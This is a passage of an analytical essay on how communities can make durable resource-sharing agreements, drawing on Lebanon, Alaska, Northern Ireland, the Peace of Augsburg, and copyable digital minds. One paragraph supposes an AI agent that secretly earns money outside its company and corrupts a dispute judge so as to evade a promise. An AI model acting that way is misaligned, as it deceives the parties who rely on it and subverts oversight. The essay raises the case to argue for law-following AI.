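A deal could instead fix a minimum permanently and leave everything above it open. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) shows when such a rule is the best possible for a person who wants to save but expects to be tempted to spend. The person also expects to learn something later, such as how urgently they need the money, so removing every future choice would be a mistake.

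The same problem can arise within a community. Suppose the first Gardeners leave a fund of 900, and a later council decides how much to spend on urgent repairs, *c*, and how much to keep for the future, *k*. Let θ be how urgent the repairs are. The founders and the council rank the options by

founders: θ log *c* + log *k*

council: θ log *c* + β log *k*

where β is below 1 because the council cares less about the future than the founders would like. Only the council knows θ. The founders can't pay it to be honest, but they can rule out some of its options in advance.

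Suppose θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, and β is 0.8. The founders' best rule is then to require the council to keep at least 400 and let it decide what to do with the rest.

| Urgency of repairs (θ) | Founders would spend | Council would spend if free | Council spends under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 300 | 346 | 346 |
| 1.0 | 450 | 500 | 500 |
| 1.2 | 491 | 540 | 500 |
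| 1.5 | 540 | 587 | 500 |

Even in the worst emergency, the founders would spend only 540. Anything above that is overspending by their standards, so they lose nothing by forbidding it. The best limit is lower, at 500. In the worst emergency, it keeps the council 40 below what the founders would spend, but it also prevents a good deal of overspending in milder ones.

Amador and colleagues prove that a minimum is always part of the best rule if urgency has an upper limit. A minimum with complete freedom above it is the whole of the best rule only if

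*G*(θ) = *F*(θ) + (1 − β)θ*f*(θ)

never decreases as θ rises towards the point where the minimum starts to bind. Here *F*(θ) is the chance that urgency is θ or lower, and *f*(θ) is its probability density. Roughly, greater urgency must not become unlikely too abruptly. Many common distributions meet this condition, and nearly all do when the disagreement is mild. If it fails, the founders can do better with a more complicated rule, for instance one that also removes some options in the middle.

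Ambrus and Egorov (2012), in *Commitment-Flexibility Trade-Off and Withdrawal Penalties*, point out that the result also implicitly assumes that the person withdraws some money in every period, whatever happens. Without that assumption, the best contract sometimes lets people withdraw more if they accept a penalty that wastes resources. A deal between communities could likewise allow an exception for a fee. Amador and colleagues extend their result to several periods only when each period's urgency is independent of the last, whereas a community whose values have shifted this year will probably still have the new values next year. Halac and Yared use a similar approach to study governments facing shocks that persist.

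The model's greater problem is that it treats the founders' view of the future as correct, so Waldron's objection to the Ulysses story applies here too. The more the council disagrees with the founders, the less freedom the founders should leave it. With β at 0.5, the founders would require the council to keep 450, and every council would spend exactly the other 450 however urgent the repairs were. Founders who mistook value drift for temptation would therefore bind later members most tightly when those members disagreed with them most.

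A minimum is easier to defend when it protects the other community. Suppose that in their original contest, with odds of 60 to 40, the two communities guarantee the Gardeners 360 units and the Builders 240, and agree to negotiate the other 400 later. In the worst case, whichever community is stronger by then takes all 400. If value grows with the square root of each share, the results are as follows.

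| | Gardeners | Builders |
|---|---|---|
| Fight for everything | 60 | 40 |
| Guaranteed minimum, stronger side takes the rest | 76 | 61 |
| Fixed split of 600 and 400 | 77 | 63 |

The guarantee gives more than nine-tenths of the benefit of the fixed split and leaves 400 units for later members to argue about. It should also make a race before any deadline less intense, because the loser keeps a substantial share. But if the Builders value every unit equally, the guarantee is worth no more to them than the fight, and they would need better terms before signing.

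### Settling terms later within limits set now

Lawyers already have ways to make binding deals without deciding everything at the start. O'Keefe (2019), in *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, surveys them for agreements that must survive the arrival of advanced AI. The parties to such agreements may be unable to list the possible outcomes, let alone write a rule for each one. O'Keefe recommends that they agree now to accept certain decisions made later, when people know more, and set standards those decisions must meet.

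An option contract is the simplest way to do this. One side keeps an offer open for an agreed period, usually for a fee, and the other decides later whether to accept. An option would help with the Builders' earlier offer of 150 developed units for 100 wild ones. Suppose the weight that later Gardeners put on wild land is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8. If the delegate makes the exchange now, those members will gain 50 or lose 50, an average of zero. If it buys an option instead, they can accept in the first case and decline in the second, for an average gain of 25 before the fee. The Builders would have to keep 150 developed units available for the whole period, so the fee could be substantial.

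An option leaves only a yes-or-no decision. Parties who want more flexibility can use a standard, such as a duty to make reasonable efforts, and let someone apply it to circumstances they didn't foresee. Courts enforce such a duty only if they have something to measure performance against. One American court upheld a contract that required "due professional skill and competence" in marketing books, because there were recognised practices in the publishing industry. Another refused to enforce a promise by an author and a publisher to use their best efforts to agree on a renewal. A duty to "respect wild places" would probably resemble the second case, especially once Gardeners no longer agreed on what respect required.

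Contract law also releases people, though sparingly, when an unexpected event makes performance impracticable or defeats the whole purpose of the deal. In one standard example, the Suez Canal closes just after a ship sets out, lengthening the voyage from 10,000 miles to 13,000, and the carrier still has to deliver at the agreed price. Treaty law has a similarly narrow exception. Doctrines like these would be unlikely to release later Gardeners who merely disliked the terms, so the signatories would need to write a release clause themselves.

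They could also require renegotiation when certain events occur. A 1994 model contract for oil exploration in Qatar, for example, required both parties to negotiate if new laws affected the contractor's finances, and to seek a solution that preserved the deal's "economic equilibrium". But some arbitrators have held that a duty to negotiate does not oblige the parties to agree. How each side bargains therefore depends largely on what happens if the talks fail, and a side that has grown stronger since signing may be happy to let them fail.

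O'Keefe proposes default terms that offset the change in power, for instance by imposing a heavy penalty on the stronger side if the talks fail. This would also reduce the reward for racing to a deadline. The Builders might accept a review every twenty years on the condition that whichever side had become stronger would lose 50 units if the talks broke down. Giving those units to the weaker side would give it a reason to sabotage the talks, so sending them to a cause that neither side controlled would be safer. The signatories would also have to define "stronger" in a way that still made sense decades later.

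When the parties can't agree, they can turn to an expert, a standing dispute board or an arbitrator. Of the three, an arbitrator's decision is the easiest to enforce. An AI system might eventually settle disputes at much lower cost, but the parties' own AI agents could cheat. *Law-Following AI 3* gives the example of a company that promises to share its future profits. The company's AI agent could secretly earn money outside the company and pass it to the shareholders, or corrupt whoever was judging the dispute. An agent designed to obey the law would do neither, which would make the company's promise more believable before anyone had to rely on it.

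## Fixed shares and shares that follow membership

The signatories could have meant either of two rules when they split 1,000 units 600–400. Under a fixed share, the Gardeners keep 600 units and the Builders 400 however many members each has. Under a membership-indexed share, each community's portion rises and falls with its number of members. Both rules give the same split at signing, but sixty years later, with 450 Gardeners and 550 Builders, the Gardeners would receive 150 fewer units under the indexed share than under the fixed one.

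| Rule | Gardeners' units | Per Gardener | Builders' units | Per Builder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 600 | 1.33 | 400 | 0.73 |
| Indexed | 450 | 1.00 | 550 | 1.00 |

The first row would look plainly unfair if the units paid for pensions, but the per-head figures are harder to interpret for a value community, because a forest is just as wild when fewer people care about it. A signatory could reasonably say that she bargained for 600 units of forest, not for one unit per Gardener. The original split also matched each side's chance of winning a fight, which happened to equal its share of the membership. Still, the fixed rule now gives each Gardener's values 1.83 times as many resources as each Builder's, and a Builder can fairly ask for a justification.

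### What indexing rewards

Indexing gives both communities a reason to grow at the other's expense. A Gardener who becomes a Builder moves one unit from one community to the other. A child born to Builders moves less, because the total membership also rises. The Builders' portion goes from 550 units to 1,000 × 551/1,001, or about 550.45. (If the deal had promised every member a whole unit, somebody would have to find a 1,001st.)

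Suppose a recruitment campaign uses 20 units and wins 50 converts. If only the Gardeners campaign, they end up with 480 units and the Builders with 500. If both campaign, the converts cancel out, leaving the Gardeners with 430 and the Builders with 530. Each side does better by campaigning, whether or not the other does, so both waste 20 units unless they can agree not to recruit each other's members.

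A community with a fixed share gains no units when someone converts to it. If it spends its units on its own members, it even has a reason to keep newcomers out, because each one makes everyone's portion smaller. When shares are indexed to membership, the easiest way for a community to gain units may be to change who counts as a member.

### Lebanon's missing census

Lebanon's constitution of 1926 shared power among religious communities in proportion to their size. The French official who oversaw it expected this to be temporary. *Démographie et politique au Liban sous le Mandat* (Jaulin, 2009) traces the arguments that followed over whom to count. Many people, mostly Christians, had emigrated from Mount Lebanon to the Americas. The 1932 census found 793,396 residents, divided almost equally between Christians and Muslims, and 254,987 emigrants, of whom 85 percent were Christian.

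The last column below shows how many seats Christians would get in a parliament of 55 if Christians and Muslims divided it in proportion to each count. The Muslim figures include the Druze.

| People counted in 1932 | Christians | Muslims | Christian seats of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents only | 396,946 | 386,469 | 27.9 |
| Residents and emigrants who left after August 1924 | 452,281 | 398,649 | 29.2 |
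| Residents and all emigrants | 612,790 | 423,934 | 32.5 |

Christian leaders wanted to include the emigrants, but Muslim leaders pointed out that most of them paid no taxes in Lebanon. The two sides also disputed the count of residents. Some Muslim leaders urged Shiites and Druze to register as Sunnis. The Maronite patriarch, head of the largest Christian church, complained that officials had registered Syrians, Iraqis and Palestinians as Lebanese, and Muslim leaders made the same complaint about Armenian refugees.

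In 1943, shortly before independence, Lebanon's head of state, Ayoub Tabet, gave Christians 32 seats and Muslims 22, after counting all the emigrants who had claimed Lebanese nationality. Muslim leaders threatened to boycott the election. Negotiators first agreed on 29 to 24. The British representative, Edward Spears, then proposed a ratio of six to five, or 30 seats to 25, until a new census could settle the question of the emigrants.

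Lebanon's 1932 census did not find a six-to-five Christian majority among residents, and Jaulin's history suggests that the ratio came from bargaining over which emigrants to include. Many accounts still derive the ratio directly from the census. *Religious Groups In Lebanon* (2009), for instance, describes the census as showing a Christian majority in that ratio among about 793,000 people.

That summer, Christian and Muslim leaders also reached a broader agreement, the National Pact. *The Communal Pact of National Identities* (el Khazen, 1991) describes it as a verbal understanding that served to bring Christians and Muslims closer together and to end French rule. According to The Nation's *In Lebanon, a Census Is Too Dangerous to Implement*, the pact reserved the presidency for a Maronite, the office of prime minister for a Sunni and the speakership of parliament for a Shiite.

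Bechara al-Khoury, the first president after independence, kept postponing the new census, and no later government has held one. Country Studies, a reference series, attributes this to Christians' fear that they would lose their privileges if Muslims were the majority. In effect, a share that was supposed to follow membership became fixed, because the people who expected to lose from a count could prevent it.

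By August 1989, Lebanon's civil war had lasted 14 years. The Christian Science Monitor's *Lebanon's Challenge* placed the Muslim demand for more power at the core of the conflict. Later that year, Lebanese deputies agreed in Taif, Saudi Arabia, to divide parliament equally between Christians and Muslims. Peace Accords Matrix's *Taif Accord* records that parliament wrote this into the constitution in 1990. An equal split needs no count of Christians and Muslims, but the text in UN Peacemaker's *Taif Accords* (2024) still requires proportional shares for the denominations within each half, so the agreement didn't remove the need for head counts altogether.

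The equal split was also meant to be temporary. It applies until parliament passes an election law free of sectarian restrictions, and the accord makes abolishing political sectarianism a national objective. Libnanews' centenary page on the constitution, *الدستور اللبناني في مئويته* (2026), lists the article on abolition as still pending after 36 years. Emigrants' right to vote also remains contentious, and Libnanews' *Législatives* (2026) includes it among the subjects of ten proposals for the next election law.

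Without a census, nobody can say how far the split of seats has moved from the split of the population. Noun (2023) reports in *Lebanese Christians, the balance of power and the war of numbers* that the prime minister put Christians at 19.2 percent of Lebanese, while a source close to the Maronite patriarchate put them at 34.42 percent. If everyone else is Muslim, Christians have 4.2 times as many seats per head as Muslims on the first figure and 1.9 times as many on the second. The second ratio is very close to the gap between Gardeners and Builders after sixty years.

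An outdated ratio does not fully explain the war. Jaulin quotes the political scientist Elizabeth Picard, who thinks observers are obsessed with demography and that adjusting numbers could not repair a system that was never based on majority rule. She gives the example of Christians, who got half the seats after the war but lost control of them because the electoral districts drawn in 1992 and 1996 meant that mostly Muslim voters chose the Christian deputies.

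Lebanon does show that indexing needs a count that neither side can block. The Gardeners and the Builders should decide at signing who is a member, whether someone who has moved away still counts, and who does the counting. They also need a default in case one side obstructs the count. For example, the enforcer could use the other side's figure, as long as a neutral auditor found it credible.

### Alaska's cut-off date

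A community can also disagree about whether its own children count. In 1971, Congress settled Alaska Natives' land claims by setting up corporations for them to own. Each person enrolled in a regional corporation was allotted 100 of its shares. According to Alaska Business' *A Tradition*, only people born by 11:59 p.m. on 18 December 1971, the day the settlement became law, could qualify. Those born later could inherit shares but had no claim to any of their own.

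The *Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act Amendments of 1987* (U.S. Congress, 1988) changed this by letting a corporation's shareholders vote to issue stock to Natives born after the cut-off. A further change in 1992, noted in the statute's history on CustomsMobile, extended this to their descendants. The new stock can be weaker than the old. Under the text reproduced by Chan Robles, a corporation may cancel it when the holder dies, without paying the estate, and it carries rights to certain payments only if existing holders separately approve. The Alaska Supreme Court unanimously held in *Sierra v. Goldbelt, Inc* that the Act also allowed a corporation to give extra shares to elders.

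According to an article in the archive of the Lake and Peninsula School District, three regional corporations, Doyon, NANA and Arctic Slope, admitted the next generation as shareholders. Doyon grew from 9,000 shareholders to nearly 14,000, NANA from 4,900 to almost 10,000, and Arctic Slope from 3,700 to 8,000. All three take the new shares back when the holder dies, so those shares follow the living membership. The original shares pass to heirs, and any that pass to non-Native heirs lose their votes under the Act, as it appears in the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 92–203* (1971).

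Existing shareholders were voting to dilute their own holdings. If Arctic Slope had given everyone equal shares at once, the original 3,700 shareholders' portion of the dividends would have fallen from 100 percent to 46 percent. Doyon reduced the initial dilution by giving children 30 shares and another 70 when they reached adulthood. If all 5,000 of its new members had been children, the dividend on each existing share would at first have fallen by about 14 percent, compared with 36 percent if they had received 100 shares immediately.

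The main argument for admitting young people was that they already belonged to the community. A Doyon board member recalled young people asking why they weren't shareholders when they were Native and belonged to the village. Some Native leaders also argued that issuing shares to descendants would help preserve the corporations' Indigenous character (Alaska Public Media, 2021). A corporation that never admits new shareholders will eventually belong to heirs who hold very unequal numbers of shares.

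Other corporations held back. At UIC, shareholders voted in 2017 to recommend new shares for descendants, but the board was still studying the idea four years later, according to Anchorage Daily News' *ANCSA made only Natives born before December 1971 corporate shareholders* (2021). Its chief executive said that the ballot had left open which rights the new shares should carry, and that the decision involved much more than land. People without shares cannot vote, and shareholders who want to force a vote on amending the articles need a petition from holders of a quarter of the voting power, under the text published by Justia.

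The successful votes are encouraging evidence that people will give up part of a fixed share for those who come later. But these shareholders were mostly admitting their own children and grandchildren. The Gardeners' newcomers may be strangers with different views about forests, so older members could be much less generous to them.

A deal that names its beneficiaries by date of birth therefore leaves later members dependent on the goodwill of earlier ones. The Gardeners could avoid this by assigning the 600 units to the community and deciding separately how people join it. They would also have to stop members from selling their portions to outsiders. Alaska's shareholders had expected to be able to sell from 1991, but according to an objection in the Reagan Library, the 1987 bill in effect extended the ban on sales indefinitely unless they voted to lift it.

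### Northern Ireland's consent rule

Northern Ireland's 1998 settlement makes the territory's status depend on what its people currently want, rather than fixing it or dividing it by religious community. In the text held by CAIN, an archive at Ulster University, the participants recognise whatever choice a majority in Northern Ireland freely makes between the United Kingdom and a united Ireland.

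The schedule in the British-Irish Council's *Agreement reached in the Multi-Party negotiations* (1998) also requires the British minister for Northern Ireland to hold a vote whenever a majority for a united Ireland appears likely, though never within seven years of the last one. If a majority votes for unity, the draft law in *The Belfast/Good Friday Agreement* (1998) requires the minister to put proposals agreed by the two governments before Parliament. Unlike Lebanon's leaders, who could put off their census, the minister has a duty to act, although someone still has to judge when a majority appears likely.

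Under this rule, nobody has to decide who belongs to which community, because a voter of any religion can vote either way. The rule also reflects changes of mind that membership figures would miss, such as when a Gardener comes to agree with the Builders but keeps going to Gardener meetings.

The disadvantage of a majority rule is that one person can change the whole outcome near the threshold. Suppose a majority of all 1,000 people decides which community controls a disputed valley worth 100 units. A community's 501st supporter wins it all 100 units, and no earlier supporter changes the outcome. When the two sides are close, recruitment and disputed votes therefore matter far more than under indexing, and the losing side gets nothing. A majority rule is hard to avoid for some questions, since a territory can't easily belong 55 percent to one country. But most of the 1,000 units can be divided,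 so the rule makes more sense for a few indivisible assets than for the whole settlement.

### Shares that follow successful predictions

A third way to divide control is by how well each side predicted what would happen. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two parties who build one machine to act for both and who disagree about facts as well as goals. He asks which policies are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, as judged by each party's own beliefs.

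In his example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake evenly, each gets a value of 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects a value of 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet to an even split.

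Critch proves that every Pareto optimal policy works in this way. After the machine has observed *o*, it must choose whatever maximises

*w*₁ *P*₁(*o*) *E*₁[*U*₁ | *o*] + *w*₂ *P*₂(*o*) *E*₂[*U*₂ | *o*]

Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the parties' starting weights, *P*(*o*) is the probability each party gave to what the machine has observed, given its actions, and *E*[*U* | *o*] is the value each would now expect from a choice. The party that gave the observations a higher probability gains weight. If the two parties have the same beliefs, the weights never change. A machine that kept the weights fixed when the parties' beliefs differed would pass up bets that both wanted.

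Suppose the Gardeners see a 30 percent chance that the Builders will outnumber them in sixty years, and the Builders see a 60 percent chance. Each group values its units at the square root of their number, so the ratio of units is the square of the ratio of weights. The starting weights would give the Gardeners 600 units and the Builders 400 if they agreed about the future, so the ratio of the Gardeners' weight to the Builders' starts at √1.5, or about 1.22. If the Builders do become the majority, this ratio halves, because the Builders thought that outcome twice as likely as the Gardeners did. The ratio of units therefore falls to a quarter of what it was, from 1.5 to 0.375.

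| After sixty years | Gardeners' units | Builders' units |
|---|---|---|
| Builders are the majority | 273 | 727 |
| Builders are not the majority | 821 | 179 |

On the Gardeners' forecast, this is worth 79.1 to them on average, compared with 77.5 from a fixed 600 units. On the Builders' forecast, it is worth 68.1 to them, compared with 63.2. The signatories therefore have a reason to choose some form of indexing if they disagree about who will grow. If they agree, the theorem supports a fixed split.

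The bet is also much harsher than ordinary indexing, which would leave the Gardeners 450 units instead of 273. If both communities valued every unit equally, the winner would take all 1,000. Most of the people who made the bet will be dead when it is settled. Later Gardeners would have fewer units because their predecessors misjudged a demographic trend, and that mistake isn't evidence that their predecessors were wrong about forests.

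Critch notes that Pareto optimality is not enough for a good agreement. Ignoring one party is also Pareto optimal, so the theorem can't be used to choose the starting weights. It also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have stopped learning from them, and it doesn't guarantee that they will report those beliefs honestly. In the example here, the parties could also influence the result by recruiting. Bets on events that neither side controls, such as how fast forests recover after a drought, would be safer. Communities could reasonably stake a small part of their units on such bets, but very few should stake everything.

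### Compromises between the two rules

Several compromises let shares follow membership while weakening the reward for recruiting. The table applies four of them to the running example, assuming that the number of Gardeners falls steadily from 600 to 450 over the sixty years while the total stays at 1,000.

| Rule | Gardeners | Builders | Effect of one more convert in year 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 600 | 400 | None |
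| Fully indexed | 450 | 550 | 1 unit |
| Indexed to membership 30 years earlier | 525 | 475 | None until year 90, then 1 unit |
| Indexed, moving at most 10 units a decade | 540 | 460 | None while the cap applies |
| Band: the first 100 members gained or lost don't count | 550 | 450 | 1 unit |
| Minimum of 360 and 240, the other 400 units indexed | 540 | 460 | 0.4 units |

Delayed indexing makes recruits less valuable because the community has to keep them for thirty years before they increase its share. It also makes a sudden surge of sign-ups before a count pointless. Doyon's staged shares do something similar for individuals. The disadvantage is that today's Builders get a split based on membership in their parents' generation, and if membership keeps rising or keeps falling, the split always lags behind it.

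A cap on how fast shares can move gives both communities time to plan, which matters when the units are forests or cities. While the cap applies, an extra convert brings the Builders no units immediately. But the Gardeners have lost 150 members and given up only 60 units, so the Builders are still due 90 more, at 10 a decade. A convert who stays would eventually add to the number due.

With a band, small changes in membership have no effect, so nobody has to argue over a handful of disputed members. Once membership leaves the band, each further convert counts fully. The delegates should make sure that only the change beyond the band counts. If the whole split reset to match membership once the change passed 100, the 101st convert would move 101 units, and the two communities would fight fiercely over that person.

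The guaranteed minimum looks best for most purposes. It keeps the earlier guarantee of 360 and 240 units but divides the other 400 by membership. Each convert always adds 0.4 units, so a small change in membership never causes a sudden jump in a community's share, and a campaign that uses 20 units to win 50 converts only breaks even. The rule also protects a community that nearly disappears. If only 50 Gardeners were left, they would get 380 units, compared with 50 under full indexing.

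Both communities agreed to the insurance that gives 50 people 380 units, or 7.6 each. A Builder could object that this is absurd, but the Builders would have had the same protection at 240. The delegates could also add the thirty-year delay to the indexed part to further discourage recruitment. Neither feature helps if the parties can't agree on what a member is.

### When members can be copied

All these calculations assume that new members arrive slowly. Human communities take decades to grow through births, and winning converts takes effort. But software can be copied exactly, quickly and cheaply, as Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. If AI systems come to have interests that matter morally, their populations could change as much in part of a human lifetime as human populations do over centuries.

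Suppose one of the 550 Builders is such a mind, and the Builders copy it. After ten doublings there are 1,024 of these minds, and full indexing leaves the 450 Gardeners with 222 units. After twenty doublings there are more than a million, and the Gardeners have less than half a unit between them. The Gardeners could respond by copying their own AI members, and the split would then depend on who could afford more computers. The Builders could be acting in good faith. They want many flourishing lives, so they might use their units to create new minds, which would entitle them to more units.

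The other rules hold up to different degrees. A band would break almost at once. A rate cap would slow the transfer without stopping it. A thirty-year delay would only postpone it, and the Gardeners would lose nearly everything at the end. With a guaranteed minimum, they would keep 360 units, but almost all of the 400 indexed units would go to the Builders.

Refusing to count any AI member would prevent this, but could be seriously unjust. Shulman and Bostrom discuss the principle that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, however they were created. They suggest asking what rule people would accept if humans could copy themselves. People would probably not let elections depend on who could afford the most duplicates, and might make anyone who created copies share a single vote with them. They might also limit reproduction with quotas, or require parents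 to put up enough money to support their offspring. A commenter on the forum thread *Ideas wanted democracy in an em world* says that one vote per copy would mean either tightly restricting legal copying or leaving most copies without a vote.

The sharing rule is easy to apply to the Builders. One AI member has one unit, and its 1,024 copies share one unit, so copying takes nothing from the Gardeners. But the rule needs a definition of a copy. The Builders could change each copy slightly, or design new minds from scratch, and claim that these were children, not copies. Even exact copies might disagree with one another after a few years of separate experience and reasonably want separate votes.

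A community could close this loophole by treating children the same way, so that every new member, whether born, designed or copied, draws on its creators' portion. That would be consistent, but only converts, not births, could then change the split between communities. Indexing would lose much of its point, which was to give later members as much as earlier ones. If AI minds count at all, a mostly fixed split is therefore much safer than one that follows head counts, and each community can decide how many members its units should support.

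Shulman and Bostrom also give a reason to think that a small minimum could satisfy almost everyone. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to digital minds that gain far more from each unit, and giving humans 0.01 percent and the digital minds the rest. If advanced technology makes total wealth enormous, the split could be more than 90 percent as good as giving humans everything, by ordinary human standards, and about 99.99 percent as good as giving digital minds everything, for someone who wants the greatest total welfare.

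This works for people who can get most of what they want from a tiny fraction of a vast total. It works less well for the Gardeners, who want particular forests that distant resources can't replace, so their minimum should name the land. That minimum would also have to last for as long as the Gardeners were outnumbered. Shulman and Bostrom think such a promise would be harder to keep than to design, because the humans would depend on institutions that a much larger and more capable population could overturn.

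## Religious peace settlements that fixed allegiance for later generations

Religious minorities in early modern Europe also depended on promises that stronger neighbours might later break. Some of the longest-lasting promises applied in the Holy Roman Empire, a union of several hundred mostly German-speaking territories under an elected emperor. Martin Luther's break with the Catholic Church in the 1520s divided the rulers of these territories, and they fought two wars. In 1555 their assembly, the Imperial Diet, agreed a peace at Augsburg. Everyone expected to need it only until the churches reunited.

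### What the rulers agreed in 1555

*The Religious Peace of Augsburg (September 25, 1555)*, translated in German History in Documents and Images, let each ruler, with some exceptions, choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his territory and require his subjects to conform. According to the encyclopedia entry *Augsburg, Religious Peace of (1555)*, a law professor later summed this up as *cuius regio, eius religio*, "whose the regime, his the religion". Imperial cities where people already practised both religions would keep both.

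The Peace of Augsburg let subjects who disagreed with their ruler sell their property and leave with their families, after paying overdue taxes and a reasonable sum for release from serfdom. The clause preserved the lords' customary right to demand the payment for release (German History Intersections, *Ius emigrandi of the Religious Peace of Augsburg (1555)*). The right to leave was therefore least useful to people with little to sell.

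Archbishops, bishops and abbots ruled many territories by virtue of their office. Under a clause known as the ecclesiastical reservation, any of them who left the Catholic Church had to resign, and the clergy would elect a Catholic successor. According to the text, the two sides could not agree on the clause. King Ferdinand, who was negotiating for his brother, Emperor Charles V, imposed it on his own authority.

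The peace covered only Catholics and Lutherans. The rulers intended it as a temporary deal, but if attempts to reunite the churches failed, it would stay in force as a "durable, permanent, unlimited, and eternal peace". They set no date for correcting its mistakes.

### How changes of faith broke the terms

Because rulers had the right to choose their territory's religion, it could change whenever a ruler with different beliefs came to power. Between 1556 and 1583, successive rulers of the Palatinate, on the Rhine, changed its religion from Catholic to Lutheran, then to Calvinist, back to Lutheran and back to Calvinist. Calvinism, a separate branch of Protestantism, had no legal standing under the peace. Calvinist princes insisted that they counted as followers of the Augsburg Confession, the Lutheran statement of faith, but many Catholics disagreed.

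The ecclesiastical reservation faced its hardest test in December 1582, when Gebhard Truchsess von Waldburg, the Archbishop of Cologne, became a Protestant. He refused to resign, gave Protestants in his lands equal rights and soon married. He was also one of the seven electors who chose the emperor. Four were Catholic and three Protestant, so his conversion would have given Protestants the majority. Some of the cathedral clergy elected Ernst of Bavaria to replace him, and the two men fought a war that drew in Spanish troops. Ernst had won by 1588, after five years of fighting to enforce the reservation.

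Protestants had reason to think the ecclesiastical reservation unfair. Suppose ten territories have Catholic rulers and ten have Protestant rulers, and a tenth of each group converts to the other side in every generation. If each territory follows its ruler, the conversions cancel out. If Catholic rulers who convert must resign in favour of a Catholic, but Protestant rulers who convert keep their territories, Catholics can expect to hold 11 territories after one generation, 11.9 after two and eventually nearly all 20. The actual reservation covered only church territories, so its effect was weaker, but it favoured Catholics in the same way.

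The two sides also read the rules on church property differently. The peace protected what Protestant rulers had confiscated before a treaty of 1552. Duhamelle (2010), reviewing Ralf-Peter Fuchs's *Ein „Medium zum Frieden“*, explains that Catholics took that date as a limit, while Protestants took it as approval for later confiscations as well.

In 1629, after a run of military victories, Emperor Ferdinand II tried to enforce the Catholic reading by issuing the Edict of Restitution without going through the Diet. The edict, translated in German History in Documents and Images' *The Catholic Triumph*, would have made Protestants return more than a dozen prince-bishoprics and about 500 monasteries, some of which they had held for over seventy years.

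Ferdinand maintained that the edict simply applied the 1555 text. He had ordered a search of the imperial archives and concluded that rulers on both sides had sworn to keep the whole agreement, including the reservation. Protestants replied that they had never consented to that clause and had often objected to it. Both claims could be true, since people can swear to keep an agreement while disputing part of it.

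He also used the right to emigrate as an argument against religious freedom. Protestants wanted liberty of conscience for the subjects of Catholic rulers, and he answered that those subjects could already leave. In the same edict, he dismissed complaints that Catholic rulers were refusing to let them go.

An AI enforcer with a fixed interpretation of the terms might have issued a similar order. The negotiators in 1555 knew they disagreed about the reservation, but they accepted the disputed clause because they wanted peace. An AI that questioned them at the time could have discovered the disagreement, but it would have found no shared intention for a later enforcer to follow. The edict alarmed other powers, and Sweden and then France invaded. The Thirty Years' War continued until 1648.

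### A date in place of a ruler

The Peace of Westphalia, which ended the war, consisted of two treaties. The one signed at Osnabrück dealt with religion within the Empire. It confirmed the 1555 peace but changed how most of its terms worked.

| | Augsburg, 1555 | Westphalia, 1648 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of a territory's religious rights | Its current ruler's choice | Largely the position in 1624 |
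| Subjects of the other confession | Conform or leave | Keep any worship they had in 1624; otherwise worship at home |
| Church rulers who convert | Catholics must resign | Catholics and Lutherans must resign |
| Recognised confessions | Catholic and Lutheran | Catholic, Lutheran and Calvinist |
| Religious disputes in the Diet | No special procedure | Agreement between the two sides |

For church property, the reference date was 1 January 1624. Whichever side held a monastery or bishopric on that day kept it until the churches reunited, or forever if they never did. The rule for worship was more generous. Lutherans under a Catholic ruler kept any public or private worship they had practised at any time in 1624, according to the text in German History in Documents and Images.

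Suppose two Lutheran villages had the same Catholic lord. One held public services until March 1624, and the other had lost its church in 1623. The people of the first village and their descendants could hold public services permanently. The people of the second could pray at home, attend services elsewhere and send their children to Lutheran schools abroad. The treaty also prohibited excluding them from trades, inheritances, hospitals or churchyards because of their religion.

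It is less clear whether a lord could still force people in the second village to leave. According to the introduction to the treaty in German History in Documents and Images, the choice between conforming and emigrating was abolished. According to the Library of Congress's *The Peace of Westphalia* (2017), rulers could still impose their religion, subject to the rights of 1624. The treaty itself refers to subjects whom a lord orders to emigrate, so the protection against expulsion was at least incomplete.

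Each side had pushed for the date that suited it best, and Duhamelle reports that nobody knows exactly why they settled on 1624. He suggests that no party had proposed it at first, so nobody knew in detail what they would gain from it. This resembles Forethought's argument for signing before either side knows who will come out ahead, although here the uncertainty was about the past, because records of who had held each church 24 years earlier were scattered and disputed. Fuchs's *Amnestie und Normaljahre* treats reference dates as a standard part of early modern peacemaking, with 1624 as the best example.

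Even with a date, the rule was hard to apply. The position in 1624 could mean what the ruler had decreed, what church institutions had possessed or what ordinary people had practised. By 1651 the two sides had listed 119 disputed cases and counted only 31 as resolved. In 1709 Protestants were still asking for a commission to settle the rest. Officials applied the rule literally in only a minority of cases. Elsewhere they relied on local agreements or accepted the existing balance, and in the duchies of Jülich and Cleves they used 1651 instead of 1624.

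The negotiators also left some room for voluntary change. A ruler who switched between Lutheranism and Calvinism could no longer make a community convert with him, but if it wanted to follow, he could let it adopt his form of worship at its own expense, as long as this did not harm the rest. His successors could not withdraw that permission.

In the Diet, Catholics and Protestants could separate into two bodies on religious matters and then negotiate, so neither could outvote the other. This mattered most to Protestants, because Catholics had a permanent majority in the two upper chambers. A deal between the Gardeners and the Builders could similarly require both communities to approve any change to old forests, however many members each had.

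The two sides never agreed on what counted as religious. Protestants came to argue that any matter affecting a Protestant was religious, and by the mid-eighteenth century Prussia was using the procedure to obstruct the Habsburg emperors. Protestants formally invoked it only four times, but just threatening to use it could stall business. A veto meant for a few subjects can be used on any subject if one side gets to decide which subjects it covers.

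### Saxony after its ruler converted

Half a century later, events in Saxony, where Luther had begun the Reformation, tested the new design. Saxony's ruler, Augustus the Strong, wanted the Polish throne, but the Poles required a Catholic king. He converted secretly in June 1697 and won it. Under the original Augsburg rule, he could then have ordered the Saxons to become Catholic too.

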